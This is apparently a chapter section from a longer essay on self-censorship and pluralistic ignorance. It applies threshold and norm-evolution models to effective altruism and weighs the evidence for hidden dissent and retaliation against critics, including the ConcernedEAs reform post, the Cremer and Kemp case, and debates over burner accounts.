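How far dissent spreads also depends on how many others each person waits for before dissenting. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must join a riot before that person will. The same model applies to dissent if the threshold is the number of others who must dissent first.

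Suppose 100 members of a movement privately oppose its main strategy. One will say so unprompted, a second will speak once one person has, a third once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for 99. The first person speaks, which prompts the second, and the two of them prompt the third, until all 100 have spoken.

If the dissenter who needed to hear one other person becomes slightly more cautious and needs to hear two, the first person speaks and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two speakers. All 100 still oppose the strategy as much as before.

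| People who have spoken | Dissenters now willing to speak or already speaking | The same, after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 99 | 100 | 100 |

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) give the general rule that everyone ends up speaking only if, at every stage, more people are willing to speak than have already spoken. After the change, this condition fails once one person has spoken.

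An observer would probably conclude that the first movement was in revolt and that the second was content apart from one crank. Granovetter's main lesson is that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does. The second movement's silence is also fragile, because if any one of the 99 silent dissenters speaks for any reason, two people will have spoken and the rest will follow.

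Real people only roughly track how many others have spoken before they join in. Macy and Evtushenko simulated groups of 100 whose thresholds averaged 25. When everyone followed their threshold strictly, a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest did not. When each person had a small chance of acting too early or too late, participation rose to 100% within about 25 rounds. Randomness helped much less in groups of ten. One missing speaker is therefore more likely to stop dissent in a small organisation than on a forum with thousands of users.

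The simulation probably overstates how easily dissent spreads at work, because a simulated person who speaks too early can go quiet again without penalty. Seeing a critic lose a job over an early post may raise onlookers' thresholds for speaking. Burner accounts may also do less to prompt others to speak, because readers may count five of them as fewer than five speakers.

### When views and guesses change together

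Kuran and Granovetter take private views as given. Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, built a model in which private views, public statements and perceived group views all change. It has an old norm and a new norm. A person's private view, y, runs from −1 (fully for the old norm) to 1 (fully for the new one), and her perceived group view, ỹ, uses the same scale. In each round she publicly supports one of the norms or says nothing, whichever gives her the highest utility:

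**u = bx − c|x| + k₁yx + k₂ỹx**

Here x is 1 for supporting the new norm, −1 for supporting the old one and 0 for silence. The new norm has benefit b, and taking either side in public lowers her utility by c. She gives weight k₁ to her own view, y, and weight k₂ to what she thinks others believe, ỹ. Silence has a utility of zero, so her choice depends on the sum b + k₁y + k₂ỹ. She supports the new norm if the sum is above c, supports the old norm if it is below −c, and stays silent if it is in between.

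Suppose the old norm is to praise a line of research and the new norm is to question it. The researcher privately leans towards questioning it, with y = 0.6. Let b = 0, c = 0.2, k₁ = 0.5 and k₂ = 1.

| Perceived group view (ỹ) | Sum | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | Voices her doubts |
| −0.4 | −0.1 | Says nothing |
| −0.8 | −0.5 | Praises the research |

Her private view is the same in every row. She moves from candour to self-censorship to preference falsification only because she thinks the group is more strongly against her.

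After each round, people's perceptions of the group's view move towards their own private views and towards the average public statement, which leaves out everyone who was silent. If 5 people support the new norm, 15 support the old one and 80 say nothing, the average is −0.5, whatever the 80 think. Private views also change, partly towards what the person has just done. Someone who keeps praising the research comes to believe in it a little more, and someone who stays silent drifts towards indifference, so hidden dissent can fade without anyone answering it.

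Gavrilets and colleagues simulated populations of 10,000 people. Pluralistic ignorance rose at first because people's private views changed faster than their beliefs about the group's views, which can happen even if everyone speaks honestly. It later fell, while preference falsification declined steadily. Both had disappeared after 25,000 rounds, although a silent minority could remain if speaking out was penalized. A community could therefore appear to misjudge its own views in one survey but not in another taken at a different time.

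The timing depends on a culture's tightness. Tight cultures have strict norms and punish dissent, while loose ones tolerate it. Pluralistic ignorance built more slowly and lasted longer in tight cultures, but peaked higher in loose ones. An unhelpful norm could survive in either. In a tight culture, pressure to conform sustains the norm, so the researchers recommend making it safer to speak, for instance through anonymity or legal protection. Once a visible minority has formed, others may quickly follow. In a loose culture, the norm survives because people believe in it, so they recommend explaining the benefits of the alternative and publishing accurate polls. Effective altruism is hard to classify because it values open argument but depends on a few funders.

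The formula also gives a reason for caution about making it easier to speak, because the penalty for speaking, c, applies to both praise and criticism. If c fell from 0.2 to 0.05, the researcher in the middle row of the table would go from staying silent to praising the research. Anonymity would lead her to voice her doubts only if it also made her care less about what others believe.

The model has not been fitted to any real community. Gavrilets and colleagues chose how tightness affects each weight on theoretical grounds, and they left out unrepresentative samples, such as the loud minority at Vassar. In their main simulations, everyone observes everyone else equally. When they added social networks, local pockets of pluralistic ignorance could last indefinitely. Even where the error eventually disappears, it may take too long to matter in practice. If each round is one weekly discussion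 of an issue, 500 rounds take nearly ten years.

### Silence without error, and error without silence

In these simulations, the silent minority that remains at the end judges the group's views accurately, while a lag between private and perceived views can cause misjudgment even when no one is silent. Evidence of self-censorship is therefore not evidence of pluralistic ignorance, or vice versa. A member's account of hiding her opinion is evidence of self-censorship, but her colleagues may not share that opinion. A survey may show that members misjudge each other's views without showing that any of them is afraid to speak.

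| | The group misjudges itself | The group judges itself correctly |
|---|---|---|
| **Members hide their views for fear of the reaction** | Confused students in a lecture ask nothing, for fear of looking stupid, and each assumes that the others understand. | In a Florida enclave like the one Loury describes, nearly everyone hates Castro. The few who would consider normal relations with Cuba keep quiet, and they know that they are few. |
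| **Members do not hide their views** | People talk freely about climate change but underestimate how much others care, because the media give deniers disproportionate attention, a cause that *A century of pluralistic ignorance* discusses. | Two camps in a research office argue openly about strategy, and everyone knows that the office is split roughly in half. |

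## The anonymous calls for reform and their claim of hidden agreement

In January 2023, two months after FTX collapsed, about ten effective altruists published *Doing EA Better*, a post of more than 20,000 words, on the EA Forum under a group account called ConcernedEAs. They argued that serious critics of the movement risk their careers, that sensible people therefore keep quiet, and that many of those people privately agree with the critics.

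Some of the group had started to worry in 2017. In the summer of 2022 the group began discussing their concerns, and about a dozen bullet points grew into a draft that was mostly complete before FTX failed. Nobody paid them for the work, and most lived on insecure grants, or on savings while they applied for funding. Most worked on existential risk, meaning threats that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and many had backgrounds in the humanities or social sciences. Some members thought certain criticisms went too far, while others wanted to go further.

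Their main complaint was that effective altruists work hard at correcting their own biases but neglect what makes a group reason well, such as varied backgrounds and the freedom to contradict a leader. They also objected to the term "value-aligned", which funders and employers use as praise. The term sounds like a commitment to doing the most good, but they wrote that in practice it means accepting what they called "EA orthodoxy", a package of views that includes utilitarianism, a focus on the far future and a particular approach to existential risk.

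### Deep and shallow critiques

The reformers thought that effective altruists welcome shallow critiques and resist deep ones. A shallow critique leaves the movement's basic assumptions unchallenged and proposes an adjustment, such as rating a certain programme 12% higher. A deep critique suggests that something fundamental is wrong, or criticises powerful people. It may also sound like an outsider's, or reflect politics outside the movement's liberal, technocratic mainstream. The reformers accepted that most intellectual communities probably prefer shallow critiques too, but thought the problem was unusually large in effective altruism. They did not compare the movement with any other community.

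Their main example was an essay entered in a contest for criticism of the movement. It warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. The writer used a pseudonym for fear of career repercussions, and the essay won nothing. Someone else posted a comment with reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried, then deleted it after other users heavily downvoted it. Both warnings look very good in hindsight, but their reception doesn't show that the judges or voters were hostile to deep critiques as such, because a judge in 2022 could have found the essay unpersuasive without caring whom it offended.

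John Halstead, a climate researcher who had worked at a prominent effective altruist organisation, offered a counterexample in the comments. He and a colleague had argued that most of the money effective altruists had spent was highly suboptimal, which is surely a deep critique. He said people had rewarded him for it because they found the arguments good. He also mentioned Leopold Aschenbrenner, who benefited from criticising the movement's views on economic growth when he was very young.

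The reformers replied that Halstead was well known, had worked at a core organisation and held fairly orthodox views, so his critiques were always going to be more acceptable. They conceded that they should have considered a critic's seniority. Loury's theory also predicts that trusted members can say more. But the reply makes the original claim harder to test. If any well-received critique can be reclassified as shallow, or its writer as too senior to count, then deep critiques fare badly by definition. A fair test would sort critiques by content before looking at their reception, and would compare junior writers with senior ones.

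It would also have to separate the features that the reformers grouped together. Halstead's critique was deep, but he wrote it as an insider. If readers dislike an outsider's tone or left-wing politics rather than deep criticism itself, a junior researcher who politely questions her field's central assumption may have less to fear than the reformers suggest.

### From funding to silence

The reformers' explanation for the use of pseudonyms can be set out in five steps:

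1. Money for effective altruist work comes from a few closely connected sources.
2. Those sources favour people with orthodox views.
3. Anyone who publishes a deep critique therefore risks her income.
4. Keeping quiet is the rational choice.
5. So many more people agree with the critics than say so.

The reformers had good evidence that funding was concentrated and that funders and recipients knew each other. Open Philanthropy had started or expanded almost every major organisation in the movement. About a tenth of its staff had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that shaped much of the movement's thinking. Luke Muehlhauser left MIRI, an AI safety institute, for Open Philanthropy in 2015, and less than two years later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. The reformers stressed that they were not accusing him or anyone else of malpractice. In 2019, the Long-Term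 Future Fund disclosed that it had made several grants to its grantmakers' housemates and friends.

The reformers thought that if an applicant admitted to "heretical" views, word would spread and she might never get money from any funder in the movement. They gave no example of this happening, and funders can have close ties without blacklisting anyone. Funding is also much less concentrated in global health than in AI safety.

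The claim that funders favour the orthodox is harder to establish. The reformers said that few deep critiques or unorthodox projects got money, that grantmakers had similar backgrounds and opinions, and that some grantmakers had publicly dismissed scientific work because its authors were not value-aligned enough. They did not name these grantmakers, so readers could not check the last point. Unorthodox projects could also have received few grants because few applied and most applications are rejected. A fund that accepts 10% of applications and receives 20 from unorthodox applicants will fund about two of those even if it treats everyone alike.

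A funder can also reject an unorthodox project without punishing anyone for speaking. A funder who thinks AI is the most urgent danger will probably turn down a proposal to study volcanoes, even if the applicant has never criticised anybody. Buck Shlegeris argued in the comments that giving resources to people one disagrees with may weaken an echo chamber, but that they may then spend the money badly. He gave the example of Open Philanthropy handing half its money to a randomly chosen Frenchman, which he said would add a new perspective but still be a terrible idea.

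The reformers' main evidence that critics were in danger was the experience of Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, whose critical paper on existential risk is covered in the next section. They also described critics who had learned to pose as naive questioners so that an objection could come up without anyone stating it. Much of this is evidence of fear. Prominent funders had said that applicants should feel free to share critical views, and the reformers were "sure" that the funders meant it, but did not trust them to keep the promise when a real application arrived.

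Even a small risk can make silence rational. Suppose a researcher on a $60,000 grant thinks that signing a critique would raise her chance of losing the grant by five percentage points. Her expected loss is $3,000, and she gains nothing personally if the movement improves. The reformers added that leaders rarely engaged with deep critiques, which further lowers the expected benefit of writing one. But if a small risk is enough to silence people, we can't infer much about the size of the risk from widespread silence. The argument also applies mainly to signed criticism, since writing anonymously avoids most of the risk, which is why the reformers did it.

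The last step does not follow from the others. Dependence on a few funders could explain why people who agree with the critics stay quiet, but it doesn't show how many such people there are. Even if only ten people in the movement had agreed with the post, they would have had the same reasons to hide it.

### Not alone, but how many?

The reformers claimed that critics censor themselves because they fear for their careers, their funding and their access to events. They also made a claim about pluralistic ignorance, most plainly in their list of reforms, where they told readers, "You are not alone, you are not crazy!" They added that opinion in the community was much more diverse than readers might think, and that most of the people in charge did not think they were smarter than everyone else.

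The comments contain some direct evidence of self-censorship. One commenter strongly agreed that effective altruists should stop treating intelligence, expertise, seniority and value-alignment as the same thing, and said they had kept quiet about it because they feared losing access to funding and events. Another wrote that people outside the movement's core notice things that seem wrong and are afraid to say so. A third said they knew many critics who were scared to speak. These are only a few people, and the post was bound to attract people with such views, but they are describing their own motives or those of people they know.

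Another user replied to the first of these commenters, agreeing that the qualities should be kept apart and adding only that it was reasonable to treat one as some evidence of another. The first commenter accepted this. So someone had hidden an opinion for fear of the consequences, and the first person to answer mostly shared it. This is how pluralistic ignorance would look to the people involved. But it is only one exchange, and the person replying may not have been anyone whose approval mattered for funding.

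The reformers based their wider claim of hidden agreement mostly on their own conversations. Each had reached most of the criticisms independently and then discovered that others had too. They then found that many effective altruists thought similarly "or at least were very easily convinced". But someone who was easily convinced may not have held the view beforehand, and some people agree with a friend just to be polite.

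Ten people finding each other is also not very surprising in a movement of this size. If 2% of the 6,500 active members estimated for 2020 had shared these views, there would have been 130 of them. They would have been especially likely to meet if they worked in the same small field and had similar training. Each might have been astonished to find others who agreed, even though 98% of members did not. The group's discovery shows that other critics existed, but not that members in general misjudge each other.

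It is also unclear what counts as agreeing. The reformers expected many people to agree with "significant proportions" of the post, which contained dozens of proposals. One commenter thought that adopting all of them would make the movement significantly worse, but that adopting the best tenth might improve it. A survey could count this commenter as a supporter or an opponent, depending on its wording.

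In a footnote to the post, the reformers remarked that many ordinary members seemed more orthodox than the people who had come up with the movement's ideas. If these members are orthodox in private too, hidden doubt may be more common among the leaders than among their followers. But they may only sound orthodox, which would be further evidence of the conformity that the reformers described. The survey of intellectual diversity that the reformers recommended could have helped to show which explanation is right.

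### How readers responded

The reformers asked readers to vote on whether the post was useful, not whether they agreed with it. They later republished it in parts, which attracted little interest. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, the part about deep critiques and pseudonyms, received 8 points in February. The low score is weak evidence of hostility, since most interested readers had probably seen the text a month before. Other scores suggest that voters were not simply defending the status quo. A post from the same week called "Effective Altruism Governance: still a non-issue" scored −19, while a critical post about the movement's university groups received 381 points later that year.

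Many commenters welcomed the effort but were sceptical of the proposals. Halstead thought the reforms would turn effective altruism into another branch of left-wing environmentalism. The reformers said few of them would accept that label. Halstead also challenged their claim that groups benefit from diversity along "essentially all dimensions", arguing that they presumably did not want more religious fundamentalists. They conceded that the claim was overstated.

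Readers could check that sort of claim even though the post was anonymous. For example, a commenter with a doctorate in cognitive science objected that leading researchers in the field do not take one of the post's cited experts seriously. But readers could not check the reformers' reports of what grantmakers had said in front of them.

In what became the top comment, Shlegeris argued that the reforms had not happened because the people able to make them did not think they were good ideas, and that the post was unlikely to change their minds. He suggested that the reformers try harder to understand why those people disagreed, or start competing organisations. Several users found this dismissive. One, who had also written critical posts, feared that the comment would discourage others. Shlegeris replied that he would prefer a forum without that person's critical writing, which he found unhelpful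 and distracting.

Another user objected that a newcomer who read this might delete her drafts. Shlegeris no longer made grants, but he was a senior figure whose opinion of someone could spread. He replied that he rarely thought much worse of someone because of one piece of writing, and that people in the movement "underestimate how forgiving people are". If he is right, members are misjudging how others will react to criticism, which is a different mistake from misjudging how many people agree with it. The exchange still gives a cautious reader some reason to worry, but it also shows several users openly criticising a well-connected person on the movement's main forum.

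### Evidence that suppression would erase

Halstead asked the reformers which major critics, apart from Cremer and Kemp, had used pseudonyms or suffered serious consequences. They answered that the chilling effect stops people from publishing, "so of course there are few examples to point to".

This is true of essays that nobody wrote, but Halstead had asked about pseudonymous critiques and punished critics, which can exist only if somebody has spoken. The reformers then offered their own post as an example, along with the commenters who said they had kept quiet. Halstead thought it somewhat self-fulfilling to publish under a pseudonym and then cite this as proof that people need pseudonyms. He had a point about the post, but not about the commenters, who were reporting silence that began before it appeared.

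A lack of signed critiques isn't evidence of a chilling effect either, since a contented movement would also produce few of them. Anonymous critiques from many separate people would be more informative. Suppose an observer initially considers a fearful movement and a contented one equally likely. If she thinks such critiques have a 60% chance of appearing in a fearful movement and a 20% chance in a contented one, seeing them raises her estimate that the movement is fearful to 75%. She would need to be confident that the critics were separate people.

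People on the other side of the argument reasoned the same way. Halstead wrote that it was "career suicide" to criticise diversity, and that even discussing the counter-evidence on the forum might harm him. The reformers thought this was overstated. When another commenter asked what share of academics had suffered for such mild criticism, someone responded by asking what percentage of Chinese people had ever been arrested for subversion. The reply is fair, because a threat can frighten nearly everyone even if few people are punished. But anyone with an unpopular opinion can make the same argument, so it cannot establish whose fear is justified.

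Silence does leave other traces, in people's memories, unfinished drafts and funders' records. Several findings would count against the reformers:

- Former members no longer need the movement's money. If researchers interviewed a broad sample of them and hardly any recalled shelving a critique out of fear, self-censorship would look rare.
- Funders could compare applicants who had signed deep critiques with similar applicants who had not. Equal success rates would suggest that the danger was small, at least for people bold enough to sign.
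- Some members move from short grants to secure jobs elsewhere. If they became no more critical afterwards, fear of funders was probably not what had held them back.
- A trustworthy anonymous survey might show that members guess each other's views accurately. The claim of hidden agreement would then fail, even if every report of fear were true.

Anonymous writers still have some reasons to hold back. The reformers accused effective altruism of sometimes being close to racist and even fascist ideas, but only in a footnote, because they feared that a full section would cause an uproar and distract from everything else. One commenter replied that accusations like this are why people with other politics use pseudonyms.

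### Other critics, named and unnamed

In 2020, 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to effective altruists, published anonymous answers about the community's flaws. Because the charity had interviewed the contributors, readers could be confident that they were real and distinct people, which a group account cannot guarantee. But a central organisation had chosen them, so their answers may be weak evidence of what junior or estranged members thought.

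In 2022, Evan Gaensbauer published a post under his own name about a "culture of fear" in effective altruism. Signing such a complaint partly weakens it, since the writer was evidently not too afraid to make it. But one person's willingness to sign doesn't show that signing is safe for someone whose rent depends on the next grant. Because Gaensbauer used his name, readers could at least ask him what he had seen.

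In 2023 an anonymous account called Omega published critiques of two AI safety organisations, Redwood Research and Conjecture. Criticism of one organisation's research or management is easier to check than a claim about a movement's hidden opinions, because the organisation can answer it point by point. The critics also have more obvious reasons to stay anonymous, since AI safety is a small field and they may later want to work with the people they criticise.

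### What became of the reforms

The reformers attached deadlines to many of their proposals, and some of these have now passed.

| Proposal, January 2023 | Deadline | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Give every forum user an equal vote | 3 months | Votes from users with more karma still count for more |
| Split the big funders, such as Open Philanthropy and EA Funds, into smaller independent bodies | 3 years | Coefficient Giving, the former Open Philanthropy, directed a record sum in 2025, and CEA has taken over EA Funds |
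| Halve each institution's reliance on effective altruist funders and tech billionaires | 5 years | Not yet due; many of Coefficient's top grantees want less than half their income from any one source |

The reformers also wanted funders to pay known critics for a year to write deep critiques, and institutions to protect whistleblowers. A commenter who seems to have worked on the forum said that CEA was about to test whether a more democratic voting system would pick out the posts that users found most valuable. The commenter expected the results to change the front page in some way.

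The reformers' most disputed idea was to let members decide how to spend the movement's money. Halstead objected that a vote over roughly $10 billion would attract people with no interest in effective altruism. The reformers suggested limiting the vote to people who had, for example, kept a pledge to donate or worked at an effective altruist organisation. They put the same suggestion to a forum user called Dustin, presumably Moskovitz, and asked whether solving this problem would change his mind. Halstead proposed a smaller trial in which a single fund would be run democratically to see whether anyone gave to it, though he would not give to it himself. Because donors can give privately, the trial would have been a modest test of hidden support, but many who wanted more say had little money to give. Users were still debating in April 2025 whether the movement should elect some of its leaders.

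ConcernedEAs said they would probably stay anonymous until they saw "costly signals" that deep critics would not suffer for speaking publicly. By this they meant actions that, unlike promises, would be hard to fake, above all appointing people with much more varied views to the bodies that award grants and jobs.

One commenter, who hinted at being among the movement's leaders, agreed with the vast majority of the post's specific points and asked what the reformers wanted done the next day and the next week. The reformers answered by private message. When another user objected that a group demanding transparency should reply in public, the reformers said they were protecting both sides' anonymity.

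## Whether critics have lost jobs, grants or standing

The reformers would not sign their names because they expected to suffer for it. Whether people in these communities fear retaliation, whether it happens and whether the fear is reasonable are separate questions. Fear is the easiest to document because frightened people often say so. Retaliation is harder to document because rejected applicants rarely learn the real reason. The fear can be reasonable even if retaliation almost never happens, just as it is reasonable to insure a house that will probably never burn down.

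Retaliation means that someone with power over a person's job, grant or reputation harms them because they voiced an opinion. A funder is not retaliating if it rejects a critic's proposal because the proposal is weak, or because the funder has lost interest in the whole cause. But outsiders usually see only the loss and have to guess the reason.

### Scholars who feared for their funding

In December 2021, Cremer and Kemp published a paper criticising the study of existential risk, especially what they called its "techno-utopian approach". Their forum post about it, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), is mostly about how people had treated them. The paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they had picked as likely sceptics. Many reviewers had argued with them carefully and respectfully, but others had accused them of bad intentions. Cremer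 and Kemp wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the disputes.

Cremer and Kemp's most serious charge was that some people, often senior scholars, had tried to stop their paper from being published. These scholars privately told them that criticising central figures in effective altruism would make it impossible to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp did not say anyone had lost a grant, and they wrote that they did not know whether the scholars' worries were justified.

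Several funders replied in the comments. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, said he was sorry about what the critics had gone through and offered to help fund in-depth critical work. Another grantmaker promised not to hold such criticism against anyone in his decisions. An Open Philanthropy representative was glad the paper was out and wrote that whoever had predicted the funders' anger "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds said it was also interested in funding critiques.

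The fullest reply came from a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), who disclosed that he was about to start work at Open Philanthropy. He pointed out that one of the two authors worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which had dozens of researchers and a steady flow of Open Philanthropy grants. He found it inconceivable that the institute would lose those grants over one paper. The other author worked at a Cambridge centre that did not appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database, so there was no grant to cut. The former employee had spent three years at CEA, had heard many private conversations among leaders, and had looked for proof of retaliation and found none. Another critic had reportedly spent months collecting stories of censorship, but the resulting article described only one incident, in which a moderator deleted a Facebook post in 2013, a decision the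 moderator now considered a mistake.

Cremer mostly agreed with him. She had asked the scholars for their evidence and found it unconvincing, and her own dealings with people at Open Philanthropy suggested that they would not punish critics. But she was troubled that the scholars had influence over the funding and jobs of more junior researchers, and had acted on their fear. A funder can therefore tolerate criticism while people lower down suppress it on the funder's behalf. The funder's reassurance doesn't help junior researchers much if their supervisors don't believe it.

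The case is good evidence of fear and of pressure not to publish, but not of lost funding. The effect on Cremer and Kemp's standing is less clear. They reported broken relationships, but nobody else could verify this, and the people they accused never gave their side because Cremer and Kemp had kept them anonymous. Some of the hostility may have been ordinary academic criticism. One commenter thought the paper tried to cover too much and ignored obvious counterarguments, and added that it is reasonable for poor criticism to harm a researcher's prospects. Another user replied that it's hard to separate judging a paper's quality from disagreeing with its conclusion. A funder who sincerely believes a critique is bad may be unable to tell whether she is protecting standards or punishing dissent.

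### An email about wild animals

A dispute at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, is easier to examine because both sides used their names. Saulius Šimčikas worked there on wild animal welfare. Open Philanthropy asked him for his opinion of a grant in that area, and he spent about half an hour listing pros and cons. He recommended the grant but added that he didn't think effective altruists should fund many researchers in the field, because he did not find it very promising.

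Šimčikas later wrote on the forum that when Rethink Priorities asked him to resign, it gave this sentence as one of its reasons. He said someone told him it was not okay to write such a thing because Open Philanthropy was a main funder of the organisation's work on wild animals. He soon added that this sounded more dramatic than it was. He had already announced he would leave in three months, and he thought the organisation asked him to go sooner mainly because a colleague no longer wanted to work with him.

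Marcus Davis, the co-chief executive, answered that neither the email nor the disagreement about wild animals was the reason for the resignation. Rethink Priorities had declined to publish Šimčikas's sceptical articles under its own name. Davis said this was a judgement about the work and had nothing to do with Open Philanthropy. But Davis had encouraged Šimčikas to publish them himself and let him finish them during working hours, which Šimčikas confirmed and called very kind.

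A researcher was probably rebuked for giving a funder his honest opinion, but both sides agree that this wasn't the main reason he left. The policy Davis described matters more for other employees. Managers wanted to know beforehand if a researcher was going to send a funder something that implied it should stop or seriously reduce its support for a department. Davis said this was a matter of clarity and tact, since a funder might mistake one person's opinion for the organisation's.

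Šimčikas objected that nobody would have needed a warning if he had been enthusiastic. Suppose a funder asks ten researchers about a cause that half of them favour. The five enthusiasts reply at once, but only two of the sceptics think it is worth an awkward conversation with a busy director. Five of the seven people the funder hears from, or 71%, are then in favour. The funder gets the wrong impression even though no one has lied or forbidden anything.

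Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure and also makes grants, called the policy "a very substantial tax on sharing information with funders". His own staff could give a confidential opinion of Lightcone without telling him. Rethink Priorities replied that it had about 70 people to Lightcone's seven and needed more formal rules. A larger staff makes misunderstandings more likely, but a simpler remedy would be for researchers to say that they are speaking for themselves.

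Vasco Grilo, another researcher, wanted to know how common experiences like this were. In early 2024 he invited forum users to report how much pressure they felt against publicly expressing views that differed from those of their manager or organisation. Twelve people answered:

| Pressure reported | Answers |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Mild | 2 |
| Moderate | 2 |
| Significant | 1 |
| Extreme | 5 |

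Of the five people who reported extreme pressure, three were a British civil servant, a lawyer outside the movement and a call-centre worker at a retail company. The other two gave no details. Only three respondents identified an effective altruist employer, and they reported mild pressure or none. This is weak evidence that such employers exert little pressure, because the answers were public and people under real pressure had good reason not to name their employers. Grilo, one of the twelve, had publicly questioned the case for his own organisation's work on food supplies after a nuclear war. He suspected it would have preferred that he didn't, but he had no trouble renewing his contract.

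### When the money leaves

In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding several smaller causes that together received less than 5% of its yearly giving. They included wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and research on whether digital minds could matter morally. One wild animal organisation lost the source of about half its budget. Open Philanthropy's head, Alexander Berger, apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise and warned that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk.

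Good Ventures said it wanted fewer strategies, ones that its leaders believed in and had time for. Habryka suspected that this was a polite way of saying it would avoid topics and people that could embarrass the donors. He called the policy closer to a blacklist than a change of priorities, and predicted that it would discourage people from thinking openly about strange questions. He had his own grievances with Open Philanthropy, which had stopped funding Lightcone's programmes other than LessWrong and had discouraged him from building alternative sources of grants.

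Moskovitz, who joined the discussion, acknowledged that his decisions had a chilling effect, said he had not intended one and offered to try to reduce it. He thought "PR risk" was too narrow a description, because each controversial grant also used up his attention, energy and political influence, and he did not want to discover that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed. He had first tried to make exceptions case by case, but could not predict well enough which grants he would regret. Berger said the decision was Good Ventures' and not Open Philanthropy's. He agreed that his staff would lose some grants they considered valuable, though he would not call the change huge.

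Most of these losses do not fit the definition of retaliation. A shrimp researcher, for example, could not have kept her grant by staying quiet, because the funder had stopped paying for the subject. Moskovitz's remark about platforms describes something closer to retaliation, since some organisations were apparently at risk because of what their guests or associates said, but that is still different from punishing people who criticise a funder. In October 2025 Good Ventures partly reversed its exit, saying it was again willing to support work on digital minds.

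The exchange also shows why grantees find it hard to judge their own risk. Moskovitz said he would not explain particular decisions because every detail gave people something new to attack, so he chose "to be less legible instead". Grantees who don't know why others lost funding may start avoiding anything that might have been the reason.

Money from the AI industry could create a similar problem. In *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, jenn (2025) recalled that in spring 2022, when FTX's money was plentiful, forum users had begun to worry about people feigning interest in a cause to get a grant. One user had seen people online recommend this as an easy way to make $10,000. The community was only starting to discuss the problem when FTX collapsed, and jenn found the discussion relevant again with gifts from Anthropic employees on the way. Feigned agreement is preference falsification,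 and generous funding can encourage it even if nobody punishes critics. Such pretence would also make real doubters feel more alone.

By 2026, with Anthropic's shares on the market, people also worried that charities would soften their criticism of companies whose employees supported them. AI companies had been restricting what their own staff could publish since around 2022, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, but that is poor evidence of how those staff will treat the charities they support. Because little of the Anthropic money has reached charities yet, few of these donors have had a chance to stop funding a critic. Some charities could already be softening their criticism in anticipation, which would leave no case to document.

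### What burner accounts are evidence of

In early February 2023, a few weeks after the reformers' post, forum users debated why so many critics were using burner accounts. *The number of burner accounts is too damn high* (2023) argued that some of these critics were cowards, but also that the community should fix whatever was frightening the rest.

One commenter suspected that the fear was self-reinforcing, because a few people claim to have suffered for criticising the movement, others read this and post anonymously, and each anonymous post makes using a real name seem more dangerous. The commenter accepted that retaliation had probably happened at some point but did not believe it was widespread, particularly since many of the anonymous posts were so mild.

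Burner accounts make it hard to tell whether several reports of retaliation are independent or repeat the same story, and a reader who treats repetition as independent evidence can be badly misled. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 10% chance that critics regularly suffer retaliation, and that each independent report doubles the odds. Five independent reports would raise her estimate to 78%, but five repetitions of one story from the forum should raise it only to 18%.

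Another commenter added that people have a motive to cite retaliation even when they fear something else, because readers sympathise with someone who might lose her job but think less of someone who just doesn't want funny looks. Some people using burner accounts in the discussion did fear something else. One said he was comfortable voicing his opinions at his local group but was hiding from journalists, who might quote him as a eugenicist.

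The commenter who called retaliation a respectable excuse still thought effective altruist institutions punished people for "not toeing the line", about as much as other white-collar employers do. The cases he knew of involved office power struggles or support for a disfavoured institution, not forum posts. If he was right, a researcher would probably risk more by helping a rival organisation her employer disliked than by publishing an essay against her field's main strategy.

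*Why People Use Burner Accounts* (2023) disagreed. Its anonymous writer, who worked for an organisation that relied on Open Philanthropy, believed that some groups, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area, kept blacklists. Organisers had supposedly told people that they were on one for being "epistemically weak" or not "truth-seeking" enough, and a friend of the writer had received similar feedback with a scholarship rejection. The writer suspected that these phrases often disguised personal dislike, and saw little point in asking an organisation whether it had a blacklist, because it would probably say no and might then add the person who asked.

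If an organisation with a blacklist would also deny having one, a denial proves little, but an accusation that no answer could disprove is not strong evidence either. The part of the post that readers could check was wrong. The writer had claimed that a conference went into debt and that Open Philanthropy then bailed it out. The lead organiser replied with dates showing that funders had approved all three of the conference's grants before it began, and a colleague confirmed that it had never been in debt. The writer retracted the claim and, at someone's request, also removed an anecdote about a blacklist. Because the writer was anonymous, they faced no consequences for the mistake, while the organisers had to defend themselves under their own names.

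Others in the dispute pointed to PELTIV, short for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". *How effective altruists ignored risk*, Cremer's article for Vox, described a draft document leaked to her in 2019. Some CEA leaders were testing a scheme to score conference attendees on traits such as integrity, IQ and being "value-aligned", and CEA meant to share the resulting list with 80,000 Hours. A person with an IQ of 100 would lose points, and only IQs above 120 earned any. People working on global poverty or climate change scored low, while those working on AI or at effective altruist organisations scored highest. The test cases were real people whose names Cremer recognised.

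When she confronted the person behind the scheme, he told her that CEA had abandoned it. By her account, he also agreed that the community should know about it, but nobody announced anything. Some forum users thought the draft was much like the databases ordinary charities use to track potential donors and recruits, though probably few of those include estimates of people's intelligence. One also argued that someone who cares enough to write a long critical post usually shares the movement's values.

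No one has shown that CEA used the scores to turn anybody away, so PELTIV is not a case of retaliation. But it makes the fear of secret files easier to understand, because someone who learns that a central organisation once considered ranking people by their alignment and cause can reasonably wonder what else it records.

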